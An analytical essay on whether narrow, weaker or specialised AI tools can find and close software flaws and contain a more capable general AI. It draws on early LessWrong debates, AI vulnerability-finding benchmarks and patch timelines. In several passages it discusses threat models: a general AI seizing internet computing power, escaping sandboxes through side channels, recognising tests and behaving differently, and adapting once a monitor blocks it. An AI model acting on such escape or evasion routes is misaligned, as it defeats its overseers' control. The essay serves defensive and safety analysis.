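# Whether narrow AI can test and secure systems against more general AI

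## The proposal, its premises and what counts as narrow

Securing computer systems with narrow AI is a proposal in AI safety. Its supporters would use earlier, weaker or more specialised AI tools to find and repair software flaws, test new AI systems before release and guard networks, so that a more capable general system could not do serious harm through them. A general system here is one that can plan and act across most kinds of task, including tasks that nobody built it for. The defences are largely the same whether the harm comes from the system pursuing a goal its makers never intended or from a person directing it at a target.

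Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid, and an exploit is a working method of using that flaw. A patch is a change to the software that removes a vulnerability, but it protects only machines whose owners install it. A sandbox is an isolated environment that is meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside. Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses.

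### A bet from 2012

An early, short version of the proposal appeared on LessWrong, a community blog with a long-standing interest in AI risk. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) lists the interviews on AI risk that Alexander Kruel published between 2011 and 2013. In one of them, from 2012, Abram Demski, then a doctoral student in computer science, multiplied five rough factors to put the chance of human extinction from a badly made, self-modifying AI at about one in a thousand. The largest, 0.9, was the chance that such a system would work out how to use spare computing power on the internet, and much of the discussion beneath the interview concerned that step.

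One commenter denied that the step would be easy. Computer security, on this view, is not an arms race that the cleverer side always wins: a correct program stays correct, and a secure operating system keeps out attackers of any intelligence. Operating systems with mathematical proofs of correctness already existed as research prototypes. A hundred hijacked machines, scattered across the internet, would also give an AI far less than a hundred times the useful computing power, and an AI firing off attacks across the network would be highly visible to the people who monitor it. The commenter therefore bet that humans with specialised AI, proof systems and better developer tools could build secure systems before general AI became good enough to be dangerous. (The thread abbreviates specialised AI as "ASI", which most readers would now take to mean artificial superintelligence, close to the opposite.)

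A critic in the thread accepted that security was possible in principle but doubted that it would soon be reliable in practice, partly because careless users run whatever they are sent. A fugitive system might need only a few hundred or a few thousand computers to survive. The critic also raised two objections that better software would not resolve. General AI could build its own narrow tools, and it could earn money, which is at least as effective as hacking for gaining power.

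The optimist found the second objection entertaining and improbable, and pictured an AI with a large bank account hiring people to buy equipment for it. The optimist still thought stronger financial auditing would be worthwhile, alongside software auditing, whether or not general AI arrived soon. Kruel was more dismissive, arguing that money turns into power slowly because companies need staff, real-world feedback and years of work, and that somebody would notice.

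The optimist's side of the bet included a forecast that within ten years most systems would have no flaws that a remote attacker could use without a user's help. In December 2021, when the ten years were nearly over, the maintainers of Log4j, a logging library used in a great many servers, had to patch a flaw that let a stranger run code on a server by getting a chosen line of text into its log. One flaw can't settle a claim about most systems, but it counts against the forecast. The other part of the bet, that security will arrive before danger does, had no date and is still open. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* (2025) contains a similar bet, that AI will become far better than people at writing proofs about software before it can cause a catastrophe.

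The thread gave too little attention to the objection about narrow tools. If both sides can have the same scanners and proof writers, the tools give neither side an advantage, and the general system can still plan. Defenders then need some other advantage, and they have a few. They can start years earlier, they hold the source code, and they can redesign or disconnect a system, which an intruder usually cannot do. Nobody in 2012 had the measurements needed to tell whether those advantages are large enough.

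### Szabo, Drexler and Aguirre

The same disagreement came up in another LessWrong discussion that year. The computer scientist Nick Szabo had written that security questions were the only useful ones to ask about general AI. His model was symmetric-key cryptography, in which one secret key encrypts and decrypts a message. If certain mathematical functions are as hard to reverse as cryptographers believe, no attacker can break such a cipher, regardless of its intelligence or goals. Szabo hoped that protection against malicious software could become equally strong.

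Wei Dai, who wrote the cryptography library Crypto++ partly out of this same hope, explained in *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012) why he had given it up. One reason was that the economics of security favoured the attacker everywhere except in cryptography, and even security software such as OpenSSH and OpenSSL had shipped with flaws that made the machines running it vulnerable. His more fundamental reason was that a full solution to security would need much of the theory of goals that Szabo wanted to avoid. If an intruding AI altered a robot servant so that it subtly served the intruder while still believing that it served its owner, calling the robot "subverted" would require referring to its goals. Szabo partly retreated in his reply, now ranking computer security as one of the two most important subjects, along with law. He also suggested a more modest substitute for goals,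 the postcondition, which is a condition that a program's output must satisfy. Other software could ignore any program that had violated one.

New tools might shift the balance described in Dai's argument about economics, but his argument about goals would hold even if software improved greatly. The argument about goals is especially strong when the defender is an AI.

Eric Drexler gave the proposal its most ambitious form in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that advanced AI need not arrive as a single general agent. Developers could automate AI research and use it to produce a widening range of services, each for a bounded task, which could together reach superhuman ability. Such services could exist before any powerful general agent, and a society that had used them to strengthen its defences could then, in Drexler's view, live alongside superintelligent agents that did not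 share its values. Because these specialised services could be highly capable, Drexler does not need to claim that a less able system can outguess a more able one. His argument does depend on the services arriving before powerful general agents. One participant in *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* had already questioned that order, doubting that development would be "all narrow AI, all the time" when general ability is worth so much money.

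In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants governments to prevent by law any system that combines all three at or above the human level, and developers to build "Tool AI" instead, which may have one of those properties or, with much more care, two. The chapter *Engineering the future* lists what governments could fund instead of a race: hardware controls on AI chips, proofs that an AI system has a working off-switch, and a national effort to recode existing software with AI tools so that it is verifiably secure. It also sets a demanding standard for autonomous systems, which should come with guarantees that limit what they can do. Each guarantee consists of a probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that probability.

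Aguirre's programme overlaps with the proposal but does not depend on it. He wants secure software and wants the dangerous system never to be built, so his tools would not have to hold back a general AI at full strength. He describes even tools alone as only "probably, in principle" manageable. Someone who expects companies to build general AI anyway can use his list of projects but would need to argue separately that they would be enough.

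### Four meanings of "narrow"

Aguirre defines narrow AI as a system that developers deliberately train for one task or a small set of tasks, and that needs retraining before it can do anything else. This definition fits a chess program but is a rather poor fit for a general language model given a security job, and the proposal relies on both kinds of tool. At least four different limits are called narrowness, and they provide different kinds of safety.

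One example applies to all four. A software library decodes image files. Each file includes the size of its picture, and the library reserves that much memory without checking the figure. If the figure is too small, the library writes past the end of the reserved memory, and an attacker who controls the data written there may be able to run code on the victim's machine. The task is to find this flaw or show that it is absent.

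A fuzzer is narrow by function. It feeds another program huge numbers of random or damaged inputs and records which ones cause a crash. To test an image library, it would change bytes in sample images until one crashed the library. It has no plans and can't do anything else, so it poses little danger to its owner. But an ordinary fuzzer detects only visible failures, so it would miss a bug that showed one customer's picture to another without causing a crash.

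A proof checker is just as limited but gives a much stronger guarantee. It reads a mathematical proof that the library never writes outside its own memory, verifies each step, and accepts or rejects the whole. Checking a proof takes almost no ingenuity, even when finding it takes a great deal. This makes proof checking the proposal's clearest example of a weak tool constraining a strong one. A far more capable and entirely untrusted system could write the proof, and people could still rely on the checker's verdict, provided that the checker is sound and the theorem states what they care about.

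**Narrow by training.** A security-only model is a neural network trained only on program code, flaw reports and patches. It could find the missing check by analyzing the library's source, whereas a fuzzer might take a long time to reach it. The lack of training in chemistry or human persuasion limits the harm the model could do, but it would still have skills useful for breaking into computers, which is the harm at issue here. Working out why the size field is unsafe is a good part of writing an exploit, whether a person or an AI does it. If developers start with a general model and add security training, the model can also keep its broad abilities.

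**Narrow by permissions.** A general model keeps all its abilities, but its operators restrict what it can access. They run it in a sandbox, let it read the library's source and allow it to return a written report. This is probably the most useful arrangement, since the operators can use their best model, but its safety depends entirely on the restrictions. The sandbox is also software and may have vulnerabilities, which a model good at finding vulnerabilities is well suited to find. Using such tools to defend the proposal therefore assumes a small part of what the proposal is meant to show, that software can contain a capable general system. A mathematically proven sandbox would help, but *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* concedes that an arbitrary superintelligence could probably still escape through side channels, which are physical traces such as timing or power use that carry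 information outside the permitted channels. A sandbox also can't ensure that the report is honest or complete.

Parts with narrow permissions can also combine into a general system. Keep The Future Human recommends composite systems, built from parts that humans can monitor, in which no part comes close to general AI and only the whole is both highly general and highly capable. This design may well be easier to supervise than one large model, but the limits on each part no longer apply to the whole, so any safety claim must also cover the connections between parts.

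**Narrow by lesser ability.** A predecessor model is an earlier and usually less capable general model that developers use to test or guard against a newer one. It might find the unchecked size field but miss a flaw that appears only when three harmless-looking errors in different files combine. Developers have some reason to trust it, because people have used it for months and seen many of its failures, and the worst it could do is probably less bad than the worst its successor could do. But this is not a guarantee in Aguirre's sense. The predecessor is narrow only compared with its successor, and people had the same doubts about it when it was the newest model.

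In Aguirre's terms, limits on function and training reduce generality, limits on permissions reduce autonomy, and the choice of a predecessor reduces intelligence. Real tools often combine these limits. For example, an older general model in a sandbox, with a fuzzer to run and a fixed list of files to examine, is narrow in three of the four ways. The software that gives such a model tools, chooses its targets and checks its output is called a scaffold. It can account for much of what the combination achieves.

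Evidence about one kind of narrow AI may not apply to another. If the newest general model, confined to a sandbox, finds an old flaw in a web browser, that supports using confined models but doesn't show that a weaker model would have found the flaw. Similarly, the long success of fuzzers is very little evidence about whether a model could detect deception by its successor.

### The argument in six premises

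The conclusion can be read as a strong claim or a modest one. The strong claim is that no general system, however capable, could do serious harm through computers that narrow tools had secured. Szabo's comparison with cryptography suggests this reading, which only proof or something like it could support. The modest claim is that narrow tools would make serious harm rarer, and slower and harder to cause, perhaps for long enough to find better protection. Tests and track records can support this claim. Both claims rest on the same premises, but the strong one needs each premise to hold more nearly perfectly.

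1. Weaker tools can find the flaws that a stronger system would use.
2. Defenders can close those flaws in time, or rule them out by proof.
3. Weaker tools can test the stronger system before its release and expose what is dangerous in it.
4. Weaker tools can detect and contain whatever gets through.
5. The tools are themselves reliable.
6. Software and networks are the route that matters.

The premise about finding flaws concerns whether a tool finds the flaws that a more capable attacker would choose. A tool could report ten thousand vulnerabilities and still miss the one that such an attacker would use. The premise therefore depends on the tool's sensitivity, which is the share of real flaws that it reports, and especially on its sensitivity to flaws that are hard to see.

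Defenders have to close flaws before attackers exploit them, and a patch closes a flaw only on the servers where it is installed. Proving the software correct would remove that deadline, but it used to take a prohibitive amount of work. Kleppmann (2025) recalls in *Prediction* that the proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code.

Testing a general AI before release and containing it afterwards both set a weaker system directly against a stronger one. The general AI may recognise a test and behave differently in it, and it may change its methods once a monitor starts to block them. Searching a software library for flaws is different because code such as an image decoder does not adapt to the person examining it.

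Reliability covers more than accuracy. A tool with a high false-positive rate, which reports sound code as faulty, wastes the time of the few people who can make repairs. A tool may also have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. Keep The Future Human grants that even superhuman narrow systems may have exploitable gaps because of their narrowness. Dai's robot servant is also unreliable, because it is a defender that an intruder has secretly taken over.

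The 2012 objection about money applies to the premise about the route. If a general system could reach the same end by earning money, hiring people or persuading them, perfect software would block only one of several routes. The premise could still be partly true, because an AI that hires people does so over networks, through accounts that somebody could audit.

The proposal does not necessarily fail if one of its six premises is false. Finding and closing flaws, testing before release, and containment are three barriers, and a weakness in one may matter little if the others hold. A failure in the premises about reliability or the route would be more serious, because those premises affect all three barriers at once.

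Suppose that there are three barriers and each fails against one attempt in ten. If the failures are independent, an attempt gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Over a thousand independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 63 per cent, so even three decent barriers would not satisfy the strong reading for long. The failures may not be independent, however. If the same predecessor model searches the code, tests the new system and watches the network, a single blind spot could defeat all three barriers, and the chance of success per attempt would be nearer one in ten than one in a thousand. Demski saw a similar problem in his own estimate. He had reached a small risk by multiplying together factors that might lower it, and he wondered whether he had found so many because he had been looking for them.

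## Whether weaker tools find the flaws a stronger system would use

Testing this premise requires a list of flaws found by a stronger system, so that weaker tools can look for the same ones. The AI company Anthropic provided a partial list in April 2026, when it described flaws that its new general model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found in widely used software. Other researchers soon gave some of the same code to much smaller and cheaper models.

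### What Mythos Preview found

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) placed a program and its source code in a sandbox with no internet connection and asked Claude Mythos Preview, in a single paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file of constants would score 1, and a file that reads raw data from the internet would score 5. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, starting with the highest rated. Each copy read the code, ran the program to check for suspected flaws and wrote a report, and a final copy judged whether the reported flaw was real and important. Human contractors checked the most severe reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

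The published examples include a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an outsider crash machines over the network. Another, in the file-sharing code of the FreeBSD operating system, was 17 years old and could give an outsider full control. A third had been in the video library FFmpeg for 16 years, even though researchers had used fuzzers to feed FFmpeg millions of random videos. Random videos were unlikely to trigger it because it requires a single frame with 65,536 slices, and a real video uses a handful per frame. Carlini and colleagues think the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit.

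The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

Anthropic reported thousands more flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity. Contractors reviewed 198 of these reports and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89 per cent of them. At the time, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws, so Anthropic kept nearly all the details secret and outsiders could check very little. The company shared the model only with selected firms and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

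### AISLE's test on isolated code

AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, ran a direct comparison the same month. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, argued that the system around the model matters more than the model itself. That argument favors AISLE's product, which is a reason to read his conclusions with some care, although he published the transcripts.

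Fort divides the work into five steps, which can be illustrated with the image library from the earlier example. Scanning means picking out the decoder from hundreds of other files. Detection means noticing that the decoder never checks the picture size. Triage means establishing that the flaw is real and serious, for instance by showing that an outsider controls the size field. Patching adds the missing check. The last step is exploit construction, which defenders often don't need.

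Of the five tasks, exploit construction seems to depend most on the strongest models, followed by detection of the subtlest flaws. Cheap models can do much of the scanning and the easier detection, and general models from 2025 could already write many patches. Triage depends largely on whether a mechanical test can confirm a report.

For the FreeBSD test, Fort cut out the one function that contained the flaw. He told eight models that the function handled credentials arriving over the network and that a certain length came from the incoming packet, then asked them to assess its security. All eight identified that the function copied data into a fixed-size space while letting the sender choose the data's length. The smallest was GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model, whose parameters are public so that anyone can run it. It uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token (a word or word fragment)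 it processes, and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The OpenBSD flaw is much harder to see. Network sequence numbers wrap round after reaching their maximum, and under unusual conditions two comparisons that should be mutually exclusive are both true. Fort graded the eight models from A+ to F on how much of this reasoning they recovered. GPT-OSS-120b recovered all of it and proposed nearly the same repair as OpenBSD's developers. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, rated the OpenBSD code as robust.

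Fort added a decoy, a short piece of Java that appears to put a user's input into a database query but discards it. He gave it to more than 25 models, and several small ones judged it correctly while large, expensive ones failed. He first ran the test in May 2025, and some newer large models have since passed it.

A reader, Chase Brower, then tried the repaired FreeBSD function on GPT-OSS-20b, which still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the test with six models, running each three times on the flawed code and three times on the repaired code. All 18 runs on the flawed code found the flaw, but 12 of the 18 on the repaired code also reported a flaw. The usual argument was that the length might be negative, which is impossible in that code.

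| Model | OpenBSD grade | False alarms on repaired FreeBSD code | Recognised the harmless Java code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | A+ | 0 of 3 | no |
| Kimi K2 | A− | 3 of 3 | yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | B+ | 1 of 1 (extra run) | no |
| DeepSeek R1 | B− | 3 of 3 | yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | C+ | not tested | no |
| GPT-OSS-20b | C | 3 of 3 | yes |
| Codestral 2508 | D | 2 of 3 | no |
| Qwen3 32B | F | 1 of 3 | in 3 of 4 runs |

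The repaired-code result considerably weakens the eight-out-of-eight result. The models did identify the right line and work out how much space remained, so they were not guessing blindly. But three of them reported the flaw on every run, whether or not it was there, and a tool that calls all code flawed would also have perfect sensitivity. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right on every run of both versions.

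### Why false alarms matter so much

Most code is sound, so even a tool with a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of them flawed, and a tool catches all 10. If the tool also flags 1 per cent of the 9,990 sound functions, it produces about 100 false alarms, and only about 9 per cent of its 110 alarms are real. At a false-positive rate of 67 per cent, roughly the rate on the repaired FreeBSD code, it produces almost 6,700 false alarms, and only about 0.15 per cent of its alarms are real.

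In general, if s is the tool's sensitivity, f its false-positive rate and b the share of functions that are flawed, then

share of alarms that are real = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b)).

When flaws are rare, the share of a tool's alarms that are real depends mainly on how its false-positive rate compares with the share of functions that are flawed. If one function in a thousand is flawed, a tool that catches every flaw needs a false-positive rate of about one in a thousand for even half of its alarms to be real.

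A second, confirming test can make a noisy tool usable. If the test removes 99 per cent of the false alarms in the first case and keeps all 10 real reports, about 1 false alarm remains and about 91 per cent of the reports are real. At the 67 per cent rate, the same test would leave about 67 false alarms, and only 13 per cent of the reports would be real.

The 67 per cent rate would probably not hold across a whole program, because one repaired function is not a fair sample of ordinary code. The function differs from a dangerous one by a single check and handles untrusted data, while most functions in an operating system look far less suspicious. Fort's prompt may also have encouraged the models to look for flaws. Still, the test shows that some models recognised a dangerous-looking pattern without working out whether the danger was real.

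A reliable test already exists for confirming memory errors, a large class of flaws. AddressSanitizer watches a running program and reports when the program touches memory it should not. According to Carlini and colleagues, this separates real memory errors from imagined ones perfectly, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, confirmed all 112 reports that Anthropic had sent it from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Here a general model supplies the suspected flaws, and a tool that is narrow in function does the most dependable part of the work by checking them. But AddressSanitizer, like an ordinary fuzzer, can't detect a privacy leak that breaks no memory rule.

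False alarms also affect the price comparison. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that a cheaper model can raise the total cost of a search if it reports more possible flaws and a smaller share of them are real. It recommends comparing the cost of whole pipelines that reach the same quality. The price per million word fragments, which features heavily in AISLE's argument, leaves out the cost of having people read the reports.

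### Choosing the code

A more basic objection to AISLE's test is that choosing the right code to examine is much of the work of finding a flaw. Fort concedes most of this in his caveats. He gave the models the vulnerable function, often with hints such as suggesting they consider numbers wrapping round, which is what makes the OpenBSD flaw possible. He calls the results an upper bound on what the same models would achieve in an autonomous scan. But he argues that a good scaffold would narrow the search in the same way before a model saw the code.

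About a week after the first test, Fort replied in *System Over Model* with a scan of all 35,000 or so files and 7.5 million lines of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. His program used GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model OpenAI then offered. For every file, the model wrote a short security briefing, searched for flaws and then reviewed its own findings over several rounds. It could search the rest of the source code for relevant text but could not run anything.

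Hundreds of findings remained after these reviews. If there were 350, that would be one per hundred of the 35,000 files, much closer to the 1 per cent case in the calculation than to the 67 per cent case. Fort ranked the findings by the model's confidence and examined only the top 30 or 40, with help from coding assistants. Several were real. AISLE lists two flaws in the file-sharing code as confirmed. The code's maintainer had confirmed the first and was committing a repair. Fort also reported a memory error about 26 years old, but FreeBSD's security team had not yet settled how severe it was. The whole project, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in model fees.

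This is decent evidence that cheap models can find real flaws without a person choosing the code. It does not show whether they find the flaws a stronger system would use, because the flaws they found were mostly not the ones Mythos Preview had chosen. Fort also ran his program on the file containing the famous FreeBSD flaw, using six models three times each. It detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and raised a false alarm in 1 of 18 runs on the repaired version.

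Three of the models were also in Fort's first test, so their results can be compared more closely. Given only the flawed function, they found the flaw in all 9 runs and raised false alarms on the repaired version in 4 of 9. Given the whole file of 1,653 lines and several rounds of review, they found the flaw in 6 of 9 runs and raised 1 false alarm. Apparently, the added review made the reports more trustworthy, but either the extra code or the stricter filtering made the models miss the flaw more often. Fort acknowledges that his simple scanner would probably miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE's commercial system had found.

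David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, ran an independent test at University College London that gave the models less help. For each of six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, they supplied the right file or files but did not isolate the function or hint at the cause. Three general models each made 18 attempts, three per flaw. GPT-5.5 succeeded in five, all on the FreeBSD flaw and one of the FFmpeg flaws. A model labelled Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once, but the identifier in the paper's methods section belongs to the much older Claude Opus 4, so that score may be weak evidence about newer Claude models. Kimi K2 never succeeded. None of the models found the OpenBSD flaw.

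Kimi K2's results suggest that the choice of code can matter a lot. In AISLE's test, it spotted the FreeBSD flaw in the isolated function and earned an A− on OpenBSD. In the London test, it had to read files of several thousand lines and failed all three attempts at both flaws. David and Gervais found that models usually committed early to some other plausible problem in the same file.

The test's design may understate what a real scan could find, because each search of a file could submit only one finding. Three attempts are also too few to show that a model cannot find a flaw. If attempts were independent, a model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each would fail all three about 86 per cent of the time, but it would succeed at least once in a hundred attempts more than 99 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview itself had a thousand runs at OpenBSD. Each attempt costs a few dollars or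 less, so a defender could afford many on important files, provided that somebody could then sort the answers.

### Repetition and variety

AISLE measured the effect of repeating a search, using a larger set of flaws. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) collected 95 publicly recorded flaws that AISLE's system had found in eight open-source projects. They gave ten cheap models the relevant files, and each model searched four times. An automated judge accepted a finding only if it matched the recorded flaw's location, cause, conditions and effect.

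The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws, or 68 per cent. Four passes found some 12 to 20 more flaws per model than one pass. One pass from each of the four best models would find 68 flaws on average, slightly more than four passes of the best model alone. Twelve passes divided among three cheap models found 70 for $66, about half the cost of the best model's four passes. Different models miss partly different flaws, which supports using several of them as separate barriers rather than relying on one predecessor. But all 80 passes combined, with and without a preliminary security briefing, still missed 10 flaws.

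Results also depended heavily on the programming language. The median model found 81 per cent of the flaws in JavaScript and 63 per cent in PHP, two languages common in websites, but only 31 per cent in C. Operating systems and their libraries are largely written in C, and a flaw in them can affect a great many machines. Simecek and colleagues suggest that the evidence for a flaw in C often lies in other files that the model doesn't see.

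These figures probably overstate weak models' ability for two further reasons. AI systems had already found every flaw in the set, so it leaves out whatever current AI misses. The flaws were also public, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. The benchmark measures only sensitivity and cannot measure the false-positive rate, although the models produced a manageable three or four distinct findings for each recorded flaw they found.

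Even the best of these results are not good enough for the strong form of the proposal, and the OpenBSD and C results suggest that the missed flaws are disproportionately subtle. The results support the modest form better, because every flaw found early leaves an attacker with fewer choices and more work.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of complete systems was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in real open-source software without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of 42 teams reached the last round in August 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours on projects written in C and Java. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models.

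The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them new but modelled on historical ones. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54, or 86 per cent, compared with 37 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier. They patched 43, or 68 per cent of those planted and 80 per cent of those found. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for them. The average patch took 45 minutes.

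DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per competition task. According to the results slides in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a task could be a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, an assessment of somebody else's report, or a bundle linking several of these. The same flaw could therefore count several times, within a team and across teams. Total spending was $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws, planted and real, though the seven teams were duplicating one another's work. The 86 per cent also combines the teams' results, so a defender running one of the seven systems should expect less.

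The competition handled false alarms well. To prove a flaw, a system had to supply an input that made the program misbehave, for example by crashing. This is the kind of confirming test in the calculation, and a weak tool can apply it to a report from any source. Systems could earn points for a patch without such a proof, but a high share of inaccurate submissions reduced a team's score.

Most of the finalists combined fuzzers with general language models, and the strongest models were not essential. The security company Trail of Bits avoided expensive reasoning models, gave mid-priced models small, well-defined jobs, and finished second. Theori, which finished third, relied mainly on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. All three were general models from 2025, well behind the best models of late 2026.

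These results support the premise for flaws that an input can reveal through a crash or another visible failure. The scored projects came with ready-made entry points for fuzzers, which made it easier to decide where to start testing. People also chose the planted flaws to make the contest fair, rather than by looking for flaws the defenders' tools would miss, as a more capable AI might.

### A model trained only for security

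The weaker tools so far have been narrow mainly because of lesser ability or the scaffold around them, while IBM's CyberPal 2.0 is narrow because of its training. In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2025) further trained general models of 4 to 20 billion parameters on security questions with worked answers. They wanted models that a company could run on its own machines, without sending private security data to an outside supplier.

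In the main test, models matched a description of a known flaw to its underlying type of weakness. The 20-billion-parameter CyberPal model scored 87.4. The general model it started from scored 69.0, and a related general model six times the size scored 80.0. CyberPal beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini and Google's security model Sec-Gemini v1 on this task. On multiple-choice questions about cyber threats, it came second to Sec-Gemini.

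Specialised training clearly helped with the tasks it covered but gave no general advantage, since the same CyberPal model scored slightly lower than before the training on a broad exam of security knowledge. The general models it was compared with are also old now. More importantly, neither of the main tests requires a model to find an unknown flaw in code. A model that classifies known flaws well could help with triage by labelling reports correctly and sending them to the right people, but Levi and colleagues offer no evidence that it would have noticed the OpenBSD flaw. They also used a larger general model to rewrite the training answers, so this narrow tool depends partly on a more general one.

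### Finding a flaw and seeing what it is worth

The models differ most in building exploits. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. The models differed less in finding flaws. In a test on about a thousand open-source projects, Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Only Mythos Preview took complete control of fully patched programs, in ten cases.

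The open-weight Chinese model GLM-5.2 shows a similar weakness. It scores less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). In AISLE's test, smaller models could explain why the FreeBSD flaw was dangerous and outline an attack. None reproduced the step Mythos Preview used to overcome the main practical obstacle, but several suggested alternatives, which Fort did not test.

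Fort regards this gap as less important for defence, since a maintainer can repair a flaw without knowing how to attack it. This holds if maintainers repair everything their tools report. When they have to choose, they need to know which flaws an attacker could use, and a tool that is poor at writing exploits may also be poor at judging this. It may report three harmless-looking errors that a stronger system would combine into an attack, but rate each of them as minor. If the maintainers then leave those errors for later, the stronger system can use flaws that the weaker tool had already found.

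## Whether flaws can be closed before they are used

Once found, a flaw stays open until a maintainer writes and releases a patch and the owners of the affected machines install it. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) traces these steps for the Log4j flaw of 2021. A security researcher told Apache, which maintains Log4j, about the flaw on 24 November. Apache had a patch ready when it announced the flaw on 9 December, fifteen days later. Four months after that, many machines on the internet were still vulnerable.

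### Where the time goes

Lohn and Jackson, of Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET, found the same pattern in older measurements of many flaws. About 80 per cent of flaws had a patch by the day of disclosure, and about 96 per cent had one within two months. Attackers had a working exploit for about half of flaws within 50 days. Installation was the slowest step. For half of all flaws, owners had patched only about half of all machines after 100 days. That figure comes from a 2015 study, and installation has become faster since, but owners still have reasons to wait. Some cannot tolerate the downtime, and a faulty patch can do as much damage as an attack.

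In Lohn and Jackson's model, installing patches five times faster lowers the peak number of exposed machines by about 25 per cent, while eliminating the delay in writing patches lowers it by only about 13 per cent. (They also say that faster installation would cut exposure at day 100 by "400 percent", which is impossible, so they probably mean a fall to about a fifth.) If AI wrote both exploits and patches instantly, about 30 per cent more machines would be exposed at day 100 than without such AI. This is awkward for the proposal, because AI tools that find and repair flaws mostly speed up the steps that were already fast. Lohn and Jackson describe their numbers as highly uncertain.

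A Java flaw that became public on 17 November 2026 fits the model rather well. The research firm Calif had meant to keep the details secret until a fix was out, but they leaked. Oracle and the OpenJDK project released fixes that same afternoon, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). To install them, owners must replace every copy of Java they have, including those packed inside other applications. The scanners that companies use to list vulnerable libraries do not detect this flaw, because it is not in a library.

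The number of patches is also growing. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in its October 2026 release, as Hackaday reported, and it credits AI for the volume. It fixed nearly 1,100 more in November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Companies that use the software have to test and deploy these fixes. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install patches written by AI agents before its own engineers finish testing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Customers get the patches sooner but have to do the testing themselves, which is one of the reasons installation was slow.

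Administrators can cope with the number of flaws by choosing which to patch first. Hackaday notes that of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 by mid-November, only about 200 were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Patching those 200 first is sensible against today's attackers. But the list covers only past attacks, and a more capable system could use flaws that nobody has yet thought worth the effort of exploiting.

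### How a patch reveals the flaw

Suppose the maintainers of the image library add the missing check on picture size and release a new version. An attacker can compare it with the old version, work out the flaw from the added check, and use that flaw against anyone who hasn't updated.

Turning that knowledge into an attack used to take skilled people about three weeks, according to a 2017 estimate cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025). In November 2026, Google's security researchers reported at least one attack operation that no longer needs a human to turn a newly released patch into a working attack. Governments have also shortened their deadlines for patching. When attackers began using a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, the US cybersecurity agency gave federal agencies three days to install the fix.

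Holding patches back would not solve the problem, because attackers may already know of the flaw. Help Net Security reported that a group with suspected links to China used a flaw in vCenter, VMware's software for managing virtual machines, for more than two months before the software's maker released a fix. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning it had no fix because the software's maintainers did not yet know of it.

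### The same tools on both sides

Attackers and a general AI can use the same scanners as defenders, as the 2012 objection about narrow tools implies. Defenders must then rely on their other advantages, each of which has a limit.

Defenders of commercial software have an advantage over attackers because they can read source code that its makers keep private, although AI can help attackers work backwards from the finished program. This advantage doesn't extend to open-source software, whose code anyone can read.

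Defenders can search code for flaws before releasing it. A flaw removed at this stage never needs a patch, so attackers can't find it by comparing the old and new versions, and no machines are left exposed until they are updated. This is probably the defenders' best advantage, but it comes too late for code already in use, such as the OpenBSD code with the 27-year-old flaw. A clean scan also shows only that the tools available at the time found nothing, and attackers will search the same code with later tools.

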